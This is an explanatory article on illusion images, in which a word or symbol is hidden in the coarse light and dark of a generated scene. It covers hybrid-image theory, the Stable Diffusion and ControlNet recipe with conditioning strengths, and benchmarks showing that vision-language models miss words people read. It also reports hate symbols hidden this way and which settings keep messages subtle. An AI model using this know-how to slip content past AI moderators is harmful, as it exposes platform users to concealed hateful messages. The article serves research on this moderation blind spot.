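# Text hidden in optical-illusion images that people can read and AI models miss

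## What are these images, and how is a word hidden in a scene?

An illusion image is a picture with two layers. The surface scene, which viewers notice at once, is an ordinary landscape, street or texture. The picture's broad light and dark areas form the second layer, a larger pattern that is often a word. People usually find the word when they step back, squint or look at a thumbnail. Vision-language models (VLMs), which are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text, usually describe the scene and leave out the word.

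One well-known example shows a group of well-dressed people walking through a busy city street at night. Up close, most viewers notice only that scene. From across a room, or at the size of a postage stamp, the people merge into patches of light and dark that spell OBEY. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the letters to the arrangement of the people's clothing. The garments are ordinary, and no lettering is laid over the crowd.

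### Spatial frequency, and what distance does to it

Spatial frequency measures how fine the detail in a picture is. One cycle is a change from light to dark and back, and the spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of cycles that fit across the image. A fence with forty pale slats, photographed from edge to edge, has a strong component at forty cycles. Coarse shapes, such as a cloud bank that fills half the sky, have low frequencies, and brickwork, leaves and hair have high ones. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, count in cycles per image because the number stays the same when someone saves the picture at a different resolution.

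Any picture breaks down into waves of this kind. For a picture of H by W pixels with brightness I(x, y), the Fourier transform gives one number for every pairing of u cycles in one direction with v cycles in the other:

F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/H + vy/W))

The magnitude of F(u, v) is the strength of that wave, and √(u² + v²) is its spatial frequency. Low-pass filtering keeps the waves below a cut-off frequency and removes the rest. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by computing F, setting every value beyond a chosen radius to zero and transforming the result back into a picture. Gaussian blur has a similar effect, but it weakens waves gradually as their frequency rises. A high-pass filter removes the low-frequency waves and leaves outlines and texture.

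Reading a letter takes only a few cycles of light and dark across it. Oliva and colleagues cite a 1994 finding by Solomon and Pelli that noise masks letters most effectively at about three cycles per letter. By that rule, a four-letter word that fills the width of a picture depends on roughly 12 cycles per image, while the texture of the surface scene may run to a hundred or more. A filter can separate the word from the texture by cutting anywhere in the wide band between them.

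Stepping back acts as such a filter. A person with good sight can resolve stripes only up to about 50 to 60 cycles per degree of visual angle. A print 20 centimetres wide, with texture at 200 cycles per image and a word at 12, spans about 23 degrees when viewed from half a metre. The texture is then at 9 cycles per degree and the word at 0.5, so both are visible. From five metres, the print spans only 2.3 degrees. The texture is now at 87 cycles per degree, which is past the limit, and the word is at about 5, where human vision is very sensitive. Hoiem's *Project #0*, a course assignment in computational photography, explains that high frequencies tend to dominate perception when they are available, but at a distance only the smooth part of the signal remains. A larger print must be viewed from farther away to get the same effect.

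Shrinking the picture has the same effect. A row of n pixels can carry at most n/2 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. A copy 40 pixels wide therefore contains nothing above 20 cycles per image. The word at 12 cycles survives and the texture at 200 cycles is lost, provided that the software averages neighbouring pixels when it resizes instead of skipping some.

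Tu and colleagues treat squinting as a way to filter out fine detail, while Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, describe it as a way to reduce brightness so that the hidden content stands out. Narrowing the eyelids plausibly does some of both. People seem to need no instruction to squint or move back. When Tu and colleagues gave ten participants illusion images to read without a time limit, all ten did both unprompted.

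### Hybrid images

Psychologists built pictures with two readings long before image generators existed. Schyns and Oliva used them in experiments from 1994 on, and in 2006 Oliva and colleagues turned the method into a general recipe for what they named hybrid images. The recipe takes one picture, I₁, for viewing from afar and another, I₂, for viewing up close:

H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

G₁ and G₂ are Gaussian low-pass filters that multiply the images' Fourier transforms. The first term is a blurred I₁. The second is I₂ minus a blurred copy of itself, which leaves its edges and texture. Each filter has a cut-off, the frequency at which it lets through half of the amplitude. The two cut-offs and the image size determine the distance at which one picture gives way to the other. In one example from Oliva and colleagues, the first cut-off is 16 cycles per image and the second is 48. The empty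 band between them helps viewers see one picture at a time. Oliva and colleagues combined an angry man's face in the low frequencies with a stern woman's in the high ones, once with overlapping filters and once with a gap. The overlapping version looked ambiguous from nearby, while the version with the gap looked like a woman up close and a man from far away.

Viewing time has an effect much like distance. In the 1994 experiments, each picture combined one scene's frequencies up to 8 cycles per image with another scene's frequencies from 24 up. Observers who saw a picture for 30 milliseconds named the low-frequency scene, and those who saw it for 150 milliseconds identified the high-frequency scene first. They did not realise that the picture contained two scenes. Even with time to look, a viewer of a good hybrid finds it almost impossible to switch readings at will, and has to move to see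 the other one.

Any two pictures can be combined this way, but most pairs make poor hybrids. The coarse picture disappears up close only when its edges line up with edges in the fine picture, so that viewers can attribute them to the fine picture instead. In one example, the coarse picture is an elephant whose back follows the horizon of a landscape. In another, a tiger's face hides a cheetah's once the eyes, mouth and tilt of the head line up. Symmetrical or repetitive coarse patterns work badly because viewers still see them up close. Colour in the fine picture helps because it ties the details together and makes the coarse shape look like shadow.

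The 2006 paper also uses text, but in the opposite arrangement. Oliva and colleagues designed a "private font" whose letters occupy the high frequencies over a blurry, text-like mask, so people can read it on a screen from less than a metre away but not from two metres.

These rules make a large word hard to hide in an existing photograph. Its strokes are regular and group strongly, and the photograph rarely has edges in the right places to form the letters. An image generator avoids this problem because it can draw the scene to fit the word.

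### How a diffusion model draws a scene around a word

Researchers usually generate these images with Stable Diffusion. Like other diffusion models, it starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture that matches a text prompt. A prompt alone gives little control over where things go in the picture. ControlNet, an add-on network that Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced in 2023, lets the user supply a second picture to guide the layout. Making an illusion image with Stable Diffusion and ControlNet takes four steps.

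1. The user writes a scene prompt that has nothing to do with the word, such as a busy street at sunset or a quiet mountain lake. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors.
2. The user prepares the control image, a plain black-and-white picture of the word at the size and position it should have in the result. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, set their words in a heavy typeface, bright on a dark ground, and fit each one within 86% of the canvas width and 30% of its height.
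3. The generator refines its noise over a few dozen steps (20 to 50 in these studies). At every step the main network works on the half-finished picture under the influence of the prompt. A trained copy of part of that network works on the same half-finished picture together with the control image, and ControlNet adds the copy's output to the features of the main network.
4. A decoder turns the finished features into pixels.

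The third step has a compact form. Let F be a block of the generator with its original parameters Θ, x the block's input, c the control image, Θ_c the parameters of the trained copy, and Z₁ and Z₂ two small convolution layers that connect the copy to the rest. Following the formula in Qu and colleagues, with the conditioning strength s written in, the block's output is

y = F(x; Θ) + s · Z₂( F( x + Z₁(c); Θ_c ) )

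The first term is what the generator would produce without the control branch. The second is the control branch's contribution, scaled by s. At s = 0 the branch has no effect and only the prompt guides the picture. Liu and colleagues made comparison images this way, using the same prompt and random seed but no hidden shape. As s rises, the features have to match the control image as well as the prompt. The generator does this by placing things that fit the scene and have the right brightness, such as a lit window or a patch of snow where a stroke must be light, and a doorway or a dark coat where it must be dark. Unlike the hybrid recipe, this procedure uses no filter. The word ends up in the low frequencies because the control image consists of large plain areas, and the generator fills in detail at every finer scale.

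What a ControlNet reproduces depends on the kind of guide it has learned to follow. A version for edge maps makes the result reproduce outlines. The versions that researchers mostly use for hidden words come from work on QR codes, the square grids of black and white blocks that phones scan. A picture can double as a QR code only if its blocks stay light or dark where the code requires, but within each block the scene can show anything that keeps to that brightness. If a word replaces the code, the same network produces an illusion image. QR Code Monster, a model released by a group called monster-labs, produced most of the images discussed here. Li and colleagues, Tu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all use its version for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Liu and colleagues also test a version for the larger generator SDXL and two other QR-based families.

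These pictures spread widely on social media in 2023. An X account for Stable Diffusion pictures posted the OBEY crowd. By November, a report that Qu and colleagues cite had documented users hiding antisemitic and neo-Nazi symbols in pleasant scenes with the same technique.

### How strong the hidden word should be

Making a good image depends mostly on choosing s. If s is too low, the word is missing or too faint for people to find, but if it is too high, the word stands out at first glance and the surface scene looks distorted around it.

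Qu and colleagues measured this trade-off while building their Hateful Illusion dataset. They generated pictures with the same hidden message at a range of settings and had annotators rate the message's visibility as high if they saw it in the original picture, low if they found it only in a blurred or shrunken copy, and none if they never found it. As the setting rose, annotators could find the message in a growing share of pictures. The share with low visibility, the most useful class for deception, peaked between 0.8 and 1.0 and then fell as more messages became obvious. The team chose 0.9 for words and 1.1 for symbols. At 0.9, the annotators read the word in the original picture in 248 of 690 cases, needed a blurred or shrunken copy in 356, and never found it in 86. The three annotators were members of the research team and knew the list of possible messages, so an unprepared viewer would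 presumably miss more.

For HC-Bench, a small set of hidden words and objects, Li and colleagues chose a range of 1.2 to 1.4. They report that people could not perceive the hidden content below 1.2 and that unnatural artefacts appeared above 1.4. But Qu and colleagues' annotators recovered the word in 87.5% of pictures at 0.9. The annotators' list and blurred copies may explain some of the difference. Much of the rest is probably because the number does not measure the same thing in every study.

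| Study | Generator and control network | Conditioning strength | Name used for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion with ControlNet | 0.9 for words, 1.1 for symbols | guidance scale |
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with QR Code Monster | 1.2 to 1.4 | ControlNet weight |
| Liu and colleagues | Realistic Vision V5.1 (a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5) with QR Code Monster | 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 | conditioning strength |

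The strength s multiplies the control network's output. If one network's output is twice as large as another's, an s of 1.0 on the first has about the effect of 2.0 on the second. Liu and colleagues had one VLM name object shapes hidden in pictures from several control networks, without any image processing. At s = 1.0, it named 1.3% of the shapes made with QR Code Monster and 19% of those made with a network for edge maps. At s = 2.0, it named 10.7% with a network called QR Code and 31.3% with one called QR Pattern, although both ran on the same generator. These figures are only a proxy for what people could make out, since a VLM did the reading, but they show that a given s does not have a standard effect across networks. The generator's own weights, the number of refinement steps and the size of the word can also change the result.

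HC-Bench and FreqBlind (Liu and colleagues' test set) are more similar to each other than to anything else in the table because they use the same control network. Liu and colleagues treat settings of 1.2 to 1.4 as the same range in both. If the settings are comparable, FreqBlind's weakest, 1.0, is below the point at which Li and colleagues say people stop perceiving anything. Some pictures made at 1.0 may therefore contain words that no ordinary viewer could read, and a VLM that misses those words is not doing worse than people.

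The term "guidance scale" is ambiguous. Qu and colleagues use it for the conditioning strength, but most writing on diffusion models uses it for how closely the generator follows the text prompt. Liu and colleagues list that text setting separately, at 7.5. Tu and colleagues report a guidance scale of 9 for images made with QR Code Monster. They almost certainly mean the text setting, because 9 is more than six times the conditioning strength at which Li and colleagues began to see artefacts with the same control network.

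### Characters in gratings and noise

A word can also hide in a texture, with no scene and no AI generator involved. Tu and colleagues make such images for IlluChar, their collection of hidden digits, English letters and Chinese characters. They choose a texture T and two slightly different parameter settings, p_c for the character and p_b for the background. Each pixel then follows a simple rule:

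I(x, y) = T with setting p_c, if (x, y) lies inside the character; T with setting p_b, otherwise

They use five textures:

- vertical black-and-white stripes that differ in width inside and outside the character
- Gaussian noise around two different base levels of grey
- randomly placed dots of two sizes
- a maze-like pattern, made by smoothing random noise and cutting it off at a threshold, with a different noise distribution in each region
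- tiny typed symbols, with @ and & inside the character and $, % and # around it

The texture supplies the high frequencies, as the street or the lake does in a generated scene, and the outline of the character is again the coarse structure. The five respond somewhat differently to blurring. Two levels of grey average out to a lighter and a darker area, so a blurred copy shows the character directly. Larger dots at the same density also make an area darker. But if the black and white stripes are equally wide within each region, both regions average to the same middle grey, and a blur strong enough to erase the stripes also erases the character. A viewer reads such a character from the change of texture at its border.

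Textures give an experimenter more control than generated scenes. The character keeps its exact shape in all five textures, whereas Stable Diffusion sometimes distorts it. Tu and colleagues discarded 5.5% of their images by hand because the character had become unrecognisable, and all of these were generated scenes. They also varied the size of the characters on a canvas of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Large characters measure at least 600 pixels along their longer side, medium ones 200 to 500, and small ones 150 or less. A character's size determines its spatial frequency, so a filter that reveals a large character can remove a small one.

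### How a vision-language model takes in an image

Before a VLM processes a picture, software resizes it to dimensions that the model's vision encoder accepts. The encoder then turns the image into vectors. It is usually a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into small square patches, makes a vector from each patch and passes the vectors through many layers in which every patch can draw on information from the others. Qu and colleagues found an encoder from one family, CLIP, in several of the open models they tested. The version they analysed uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide becomes a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. A letter that takes up a quarter of the image's width spans four columns of that grid, and each patch contains at most a fragment of a stroke. A language model then processes the vectors together with the user's question and writes the answer,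 without access to the pixels. Larger pictures can mean more input. In timing runs by Liu and colleagues, a picture 512 pixels wide plus its question came to 384 tokens, the units in which the language model takes its input, and a copy 40 pixels wide came to 85. In this basic design, the encoder processes the picture once, at the size it was given, and the model has no equivalent of a person stepping back for a second look.

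People and models can disagree about the text in an image in two ways. In the reverse reading gap, people read the text and the model does not; the OBEY crowd is the standard example. In the forward reading gap, the model reads text that people do not notice, which might happen with lettering almost the same colour as the wall behind it. Both gaps depend on viewing conditions. Someone who glances at the OBEY picture from close up may miss the word, and a VLM given a thumbnail may read it easily. Anyone measuring either gap has to specify how long people looked, from where, and which version of the picture the model received.

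## How well do people and models read the hidden text?

Models have been tested on three collections of illusion images: HC-Bench, IlluChar, and the four datasets that Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024) built for *Illusory VQA* (visual question answering). Those four datasets hide digits, clothes, animals and short strings of characters. Models that read clean lettering well correctly read at most about one in ten of the words, characters and strings hidden in generated scenes. People do much better. They read 99% of IlluChar's scenes, but made at least one mistake in about a third of the strings in *Illusory VQA*. Nobody tested people on HC-Bench.

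### Questions, hints and prompts to zoom

Half of the pictures in HC-Bench hide text, 28 in the Latin alphabet and 28 in Chinese characters or other scripts. The other half hide objects from seven classes, such as people, buildings, vehicles and furniture. To vary the difficulty, Li and colleagues used common items for half of the set (*Mars*, *dog*, a bed) and rarer ones for the rest (*Wyvern*, *saccharine*, Cologne Cathedral). A language model wrote a description of an unrelated scene for each picture.

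A listing for the conference presentation puts the size of the image set, *HC-Bench*, at over 1,200 images, but the published abstract by Li and colleagues puts it at 112. The released files support the smaller number. The team's account on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, JohnnyZeppelin, offers 56 pictures with hidden objects and 56 with hidden text. Even with the 56 plain pictures of the same objects and 53 "wild" images for further checks, the total is only 221. The larger figure may be a count of answers, since one answer from each of eleven models for each of 112 pictures makes 1,232.

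Li and colleagues tested eleven VLMs, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, in four ways. They first asked a direct question. For hidden objects, they asked what the image contained and whether it hid anything else. If a model failed, they asked a follow-up question that included the answer, such as whether the word POLO was in the image. In another prompt, they told the model to adjust the contrast or brightness and to zoom in or out. In the few-shot version, they first gave the model worked examples, each with an original picture, a processed copy such as a shrunken one, and the correct answer. Text answers had to match the hidden word exactly, but object answers only had to name the right general category.

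| Way of asking | Hidden text: models above zero | Hidden text: best score | Hidden objects: models above zero | Hidden objects: best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2 of 11 | 1.78% | 3 of 11 | 5.36% |
| Hint that names the answer | 3 of 11 | 5.36% | 5 of 11 | 10.71% |
| Prompt to zoom and adjust contrast | 2 of 11 | 1.78% | 3 of 11 | 5.36% |
| Few-shot examples | 2 of 11 | 1.78% | 4 of 11 | 5.36% |

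There were 56 pictures of each kind, so one correct answer adds 1.78% to a model's score. When asked directly, the eleven models together read the text correctly twice and identified the object six times in 1,232 attempts. Li and colleagues give the range for all their tests on unprocessed pictures as 0 to 5.36%, but Mistral scored 10.71% on objects when given hints. The numbers are too small to rank the models, since even one that scored zero on 56 pictures could have a true success rate of up to about 5%.

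A model that agreed with every hint would have scored 100%, but most models did not confirm the word or object even when the question named it. This makes it unlikely that they had detected the word in the first round but left it out as unimportant. The few correct answers to hints are weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues describe no false hints. A model that answers yes to POLO may have found the letters or may only have agreed with the question.

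The prompts to zoom were unlikely to work, because a VLM without image-editing software cannot change the size or contrast of the picture it is given. It can only describe what such a change might reveal.

A later test on the same pictures gave a higher figure. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) followed the HC-Bench procedure with Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller relative of two models in the original test. On the unprocessed pictures, the model got 16 of 56 objects right (28.6%) but only 3 of 56 texts (5.4%), or 17.0% overall. Qwen2-VL-7B, more than three times its size, got two objects and one text right when Li and colleagues asked it their direct question.

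The difference on objects probably comes from the scoring rather than from the small model detecting more than the larger one, because a description of the surface scene can happen to contain the right category. In the released prompts, for instance, the picture that hides Notre-Dame shows a monorail in a futuristic city. A model that mentions buildings has arguably named the right category without detecting the cathedral. Such accidental matches are much rarer with words, where the two results differ by only two pictures, so the text scores are the safer measure of what models miss in HC-Bench.

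### The same kinds of images for people and models

Tu and colleagues tested six VLMs and ten people on IlluChar, so the two groups can be compared directly. The hidden characters are drawn from 10 digits, 52 upper- and lower-case letters and 170 common Chinese characters, half of them simple and half with 13 strokes or more. Each of these 232 characters appears alone at a large size, and longer strings fill the same canvas with smaller characters, for a total of 512 clean black-on-white images. Tu and colleagues hid the characters in five textures, which gave 2,560 images, and in three kinds of generated scene (traditional Chinese architecture, a cyberpunk city and a winter valley), which gave 1,053.

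The question specified what kind of thing was hidden in the image, such as a number or a Chinese character, and the model had to identify it. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the whole string. GPT-4o judged the cases that simple text matching could not settle, and a manual check of 1,000 verdicts found five errors.

| Reader | Clean images (%) | Noise textures (%) | Generated scenes (%) |
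|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 20.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 25.8 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| People (10) | not tested | 99.5 | 99.0 |

The six models read between 2.4% and 4.7% of the single characters in scenes, which is not far above guessing. A model that knew whether each character was a digit, a letter or a Chinese character, and picked at random from the right list, would on average get one of each right, or 3 of the 232 single characters (1.3%). The models' higher averages on textures come from the smaller characters, which also make up a larger share of the texture images.

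The background scene makes a small difference to the models. A further test hid the same 100 characters in each of three scenes. The models read 0 to 2% of them in the Chinese architecture, 0 to 4% in the cyberpunk city and 5 to 9% in the winter valley, while people read 99 or 100% in all three. The winter valley may be easier for the models because snow and rock leave larger plain areas than carved roofs or neon signs, but Tu and colleagues did not test this.

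A larger model does not help either. Tu and colleagues tested five versions of Qwen3-VL, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Accuracy on clean images rose from 83.6% for the smallest version to 97.7% for the largest. On scenes, all five scored between 2.4% and 4.4%, and the second-largest scored lowest. Asking the six models in the table to imagine squinting or looking from far away changed each model's scene average by only −0.2 to +1.7 points.

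Three of the four tests in *Illusory VQA* are easier in one respect, because they offer a list of answers. Rostamkhani and colleagues used a version of ControlNet to hide handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and generated pictures of animals in scenes. Each of these datasets had ten classes. They also included pictures with nothing hidden. The model chose one of the ten classes or "No illusion", so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. People also chose from a list of labels. Three annotators per dataset saw a random 10% of its images.

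| Reader | Hidden digits (%) | Hidden clothes (%) | Hidden animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.47 | 16.67 | 34.89 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 21.82 | 11.05 | 25.27 |
| CLIP, matching pictures to class names | 15.26 | 13.89 | 42.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.02 | 9.00 | 13.91 |
| People (3 per dataset) | 96.69 | 74.60 | 93.03 |

GPT-4o, the older model, does much better here than GPT-5.2 did on IlluChar. The list of answers explains part of this, since the model only has to recognise one of a few known shapes. The shapes matter as well. An elephant is still recognisable when part of its outline is missing, but closing a small gap in a 6 turns it into an 8. In tests by Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B named 34.0% of the hidden animals from *Illusory VQA*, 22.0% of the digits and 8.5% of the clothes. It read 4.8% of a small set of single characters hidden in similar scenes.

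People scored 74.60% on clothes, well below their other two scores, and the three annotators ranged from 69.84% to 80.95%. The illusion is probably only part of the reason. The classes include T-shirts, shirts, pullovers and coats, which have similar outlines, and GPT-4o correctly named only 67.12% of the clothes in the original pictures. Rostamkhani and colleagues did not test people on the originals, so their results don't show how much the illusion lowered the score.

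The fourth dataset is the closest to ordinary reading. Its pictures hide strings of three to five characters, and people typed what they saw without a list to choose from. The character error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the number of characters in the correct string, and the word error rate does the same for whole words. People had a character error rate of 13.32% and a word error rate of 31.94%. If each string counts as one word, they made a mistake in almost a third of the strings.

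GPT-4o and Gemini had word error rates of about 90% on the same task. Some of their correct answers may come from pictures that contained no string, where the right answer was "No illusion". Their character error rates were about 170%. This rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors, for example when a model answers a three-character string with a long word from the scene.

GPT-4o also misread some of the clean strings, with a word error rate of 22.34% and a character error rate of 7.01%. Arbitrary strings give a reader no help from spelling, and a capital O looks much like a zero, so people would presumably have made some mistakes on the clean versions too. But hiding the strings hurt people's reading far less than the models'. Even if people had read every clean string perfectly, their results would have worsened by 32 points when the strings were hidden, compared with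 68 for GPT-4o.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

IlluChar and HC-Bench both leave out pictures that people could not read, which raises any human score. Li and colleagues avoided such pictures through their choice of conditioning strength, and Tu and colleagues discarded distorted scenes. If the 5.5% that Tu and colleagues removed is a share of all the illusion images, it comes to about 210 pictures, or roughly one generated scene in six. If the ten participants had failed on all of those, they would have scored a little over 80% on scenes. The models would presumably have missed the same pictures, so the participants' lead over the best model would have shrunk from 94 points to just under 80.

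There was also some selection in the other direction. Tu and colleagues took the models' low scores in the 100-character test, all below 10%, as confirmation that their backgrounds worked. This is reasonable for a test meant to be difficult, but the averages come from images designed to defeat models, so they don't show how often a model misses large lettering in ordinary photographs or advertisements.

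The human participants also had an advantage because they could look at each image for as long as they liked, squint at it and move back, while each VLM received one copy at one size. Tu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by showing the same ten people images for one second each, which left little time to adjust. Accuracy fell by 40 points to 60.0%. The drop is a rough measure of how much free viewing helped, though one second is also a short time to read a string of eight digits, and ten people are a small sample. Even 60.0% is more than twice the best model's average on textures and over eleven times the best on scenes.

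Free viewing is a fair test if a platform wants to know which messages its users will find and its software will miss. People should then look as they normally do, and the high scores are the relevant ones. A comparison between a vision encoder and the human eye should give both the same view, which would require a fixed viewing distance, a short exposure and a known image size. The one-second test controlled the exposure, but Rostamkhani and colleagues report neither viewing distance nor viewing time.

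The people in both studies also knew, as the models did, that there might be something to find, while someone scrolling through pictures would not. The strength of the hidden pattern matters too. Qu and colleagues' annotators could read only 36% of the hidden words in the original pictures. The 99% score therefore applies to attentive viewers looking at clearly made images.

HC-Bench has no human score. Li, Cai and Wang (2025) reported in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with their paper that they used no human annotators or subjects. They nevertheless claim that people resolve such images instinctively, and they call the models' accuracy on shrunken pictures human-level. Their only evidence about legibility is their own judgement when they set the conditioning strength. People can very likely read most of the 112 pictures, given how they did on similar ones in IlluChar, but the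 size of the gap between people and models on HC-Bench is unknown.

These objections mostly concern the human results. Better controls could lower the human figure from 99% to 80%, or to 60% with very short viewing, but they would do little to raise the models' scores on unprocessed scenes.

### Models released since these tests

GPT-5.2 is the newest model with an average score in any of these tests, and several generations have followed it. The best evidence about them comes from *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026), which introduces SquintBench, a set of 1,076 images with text that people can read by squinting or shrinking the page. Some of the images come from content moderation and hide advertising messages. When asked to transcribe the text in several published examples, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 (both from the second half of 2026) and Gemini 3.1 Pro all answered, "There is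 no text in this image."

Current frontier models can therefore still fail completely on such pictures. The examples cannot show how often this happens, because some were included as pictures that commercial models miss. A one-sentence answer also does not show whether the model had tools for resizing the picture or tried to use them.

Models also fail when both layers of a picture are text. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tests VLMs on two texts that occupy the same space and that human readers can tell apart. According to its subtitle, the models read only one of them. Decoy Font, one method the paper discusses, draws each letter with a sharp outline from the decoy text and soft shading from the real message. A model that reads only the outlines returns a plausible but wrong text, which is harder to notice than an answer that there is no text. This result does not provide the missing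 average for illusion images, and the size of the gap between people and the newest models without image tools is still unknown.

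## Why do models see the scene and miss the word?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the reverse reading gap. Tu and colleagues argue that fine texture draws a model's attention away from the coarse letters. Li and colleagues blame the many near-identical vectors that a full-size picture produces. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to training, in which vision encoders learn from captions that describe the scene. More than one explanation can be true. There is good evidence that fine texture interferes with reading, but experiments have not yet shown that it does so by diverting attention.

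### High-frequency attention bias

The argument by Tu and colleagues has two steps: illusion images contain more fine detail than clean ones, and this detail pulls the encoder's attention off the characters. For the first step, they measured spectral energy, the combined strength of all the waves at a given spatial frequency. If F(u, v) is the picture's Fourier transform, the energy at frequency r is

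E(r) = Σ |F(u, v)|², summed over all (u, v) with r ≤ √(u² + v²) < r + 1

Each r covers a thin ring of frequencies. For example, E(12) adds up the energy of every wave with 12 to 13 cycles across the image, whatever its direction. The team compared clean black-on-white characters with illusion images in a low band (up to 100 cycles per image), a middle band (300 to 400) and a high band (500 and above). The illusion images had far more energy than the clean characters in the middle and high bands, whether the background was a scene or a texture.

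Almost any photograph differs from a black character on white in the same way, so the spectra alone explain little. Models can also read letters made of fine detail. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, tested VLMs on words spelled out in objects such as shells or leaves, and on words formed by the arrangement of a whole scene. Qwen2.5-VL-72B read 73.7% of the object words and 0.6% of the scene words, while people read over 95% of both. A word laid out in shells has a visible border where the shells meet the sand. In a typical illusion image, the sharp edges belong to things like coats and windows, and few follow the outline of a letter. Fine detail therefore seems to make words harder for models to read mainly when it outlines something other than the letters.

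The second step concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each patch in a Vision Transformer draws on every other patch. Tu and colleagues used CLIP as their example encoder and combined its attention weights into one map per picture. They then measured how much of the regions with the top 20% of attention scores lay on the characters.

| Picture given to CLIP | High-attention regions on the characters |
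|---|---|
| Clean image | nearly all |
| Illusion image | 59.6% |
| Illusion image after low-pass filtering | 73.7% |
| Illusion image after filtering and shrinking | 88.3% |

The share rose as the team strengthened the filter. For the last row, they also shrank the filtered picture and placed it on a white canvas of the original size. They called the effect high-frequency attention bias.

The same trend appeared in two complete VLMs. The attention maps of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, show where it focuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro is closed, so its focus was estimated by covering random parts of a picture and recording how the output changed. As the filter grew stronger, both models focused more on the characters and read more of them.

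In these results, attention and reading recover together when the filter removes the texture, but this does not show that attention causes the recovery. The filter also turns a letter built from windows and coats into a plain light shape on a dark background, which should be easier to read however the model distributes its attention. Or the encoder may attend to the letter because it has become recognisable. The 88.3% is even harder to interpret, since a blank white margin contains little that could compete with the character.

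Attention to the characters also falls much less than reading accuracy does. CLIP kept 59.6% of its high-attention regions on the characters, but the six VLMs in the same study read only 3 to 5% of the hidden text in scenes. The 59.6% would be easier to interpret with a chance level for comparison. If the study measured attention within boxes around the characters rather than on their strokes, an encoder that spread its attention evenly could score fairly high on large characters, because a 600-by-600-pixel box covers 36% of an IlluChar canvas.

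CLIP is also an imperfect stand-in for other encoders. Its standard versions shrink a picture to 224 or 336 pixels across, which removes everything above 112 or 168 cycles per image. This eliminates the middle and high bands in the spectral comparison before CLIP processes anything, so whatever distracts it must be coarser texture. Encoders that accept larger pictures receive more of the fine detail, and they can also respond to text differently. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) compared CLIP with the encoder of a Qwen model on pictures with ordinary printed text. CLIP became increasingly sensitive to the text in its deeper layers, while Qwen's encoder still represented the rest of the picture well. The checks on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro make the general trend more credible, but the CLIP percentages are not measurements of GPT-5.2 or Claude.

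### Why larger characters are harder

In ordinary reading, bigger letters are easier. In IlluChar's textures, most models show the opposite pattern.

| Reader | Large characters (%) | Medium characters (%) | Small characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.6 | 11.4 | 48.7 |
| GLM-4.5V | 1.3 | 26.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.9 | 16.4 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | 17.1 | 74.4 |
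| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| People | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The size groups also differ in content, since only the large characters appear alone. That difference is too small to explain the pattern, because Gemini 2.5 Pro read 91.4% of the large characters, 98.6% of the medium ones and 97.1% of the small ones in clean images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception, since it read almost nothing at any size. The effect is also much weaker in generated scenes, where Gemini scored 4.7%, 4.6% and 12.0% (nine correct answers out of 75).

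A bias towards high frequencies would produce this pattern, because shrinking a character raises its spatial frequency and brings it closer to the range the encoder is biased towards. An encoder that combines information poorly over long distances would produce it too. In the timing tests by Tu and colleagues, each additional image added 963 tokens to Qwen3-VL-8B's input, roughly a 31 by 31 grid. A small character spans at most five of those tokens in either direction, and a large one spans about 19 or more, so the model must compare texture across hundreds of tokens to find a large character's outline. The size effect is good evidence that models miss coarse structure in particular, but it doesn't show whether the cause is competition for attention or weak integration.

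### Too many similar tokens

Li and colleagues start from the encoder's output. They compare the vectors a and b of two image tokens by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They treat tokens as repeated if their similarity exceeds 0.95. Full-size HC-Bench pictures, 512 to 1,440 pixels along a side, gave about 1,000 repeated tokens. Copies of 32 to 128 pixels gave about 10, and models could read them. The team also reports that attention to the full-size pictures settled on background detail. They conclude that repeated features bury the hidden word, and they connect this with an older finding that image classifiers rely on texture more than on shape.

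The raw counts are weak evidence, because a larger picture has more tokens. In one example, a picture 1,024 pixels across produced a run of 666 consecutive similar tokens, while a copy 128 pixels across produced a run of 10. The run shrank 67-fold, but the picture's area also shrank 64-fold, so the proportion of repeated tokens may hardly have changed.

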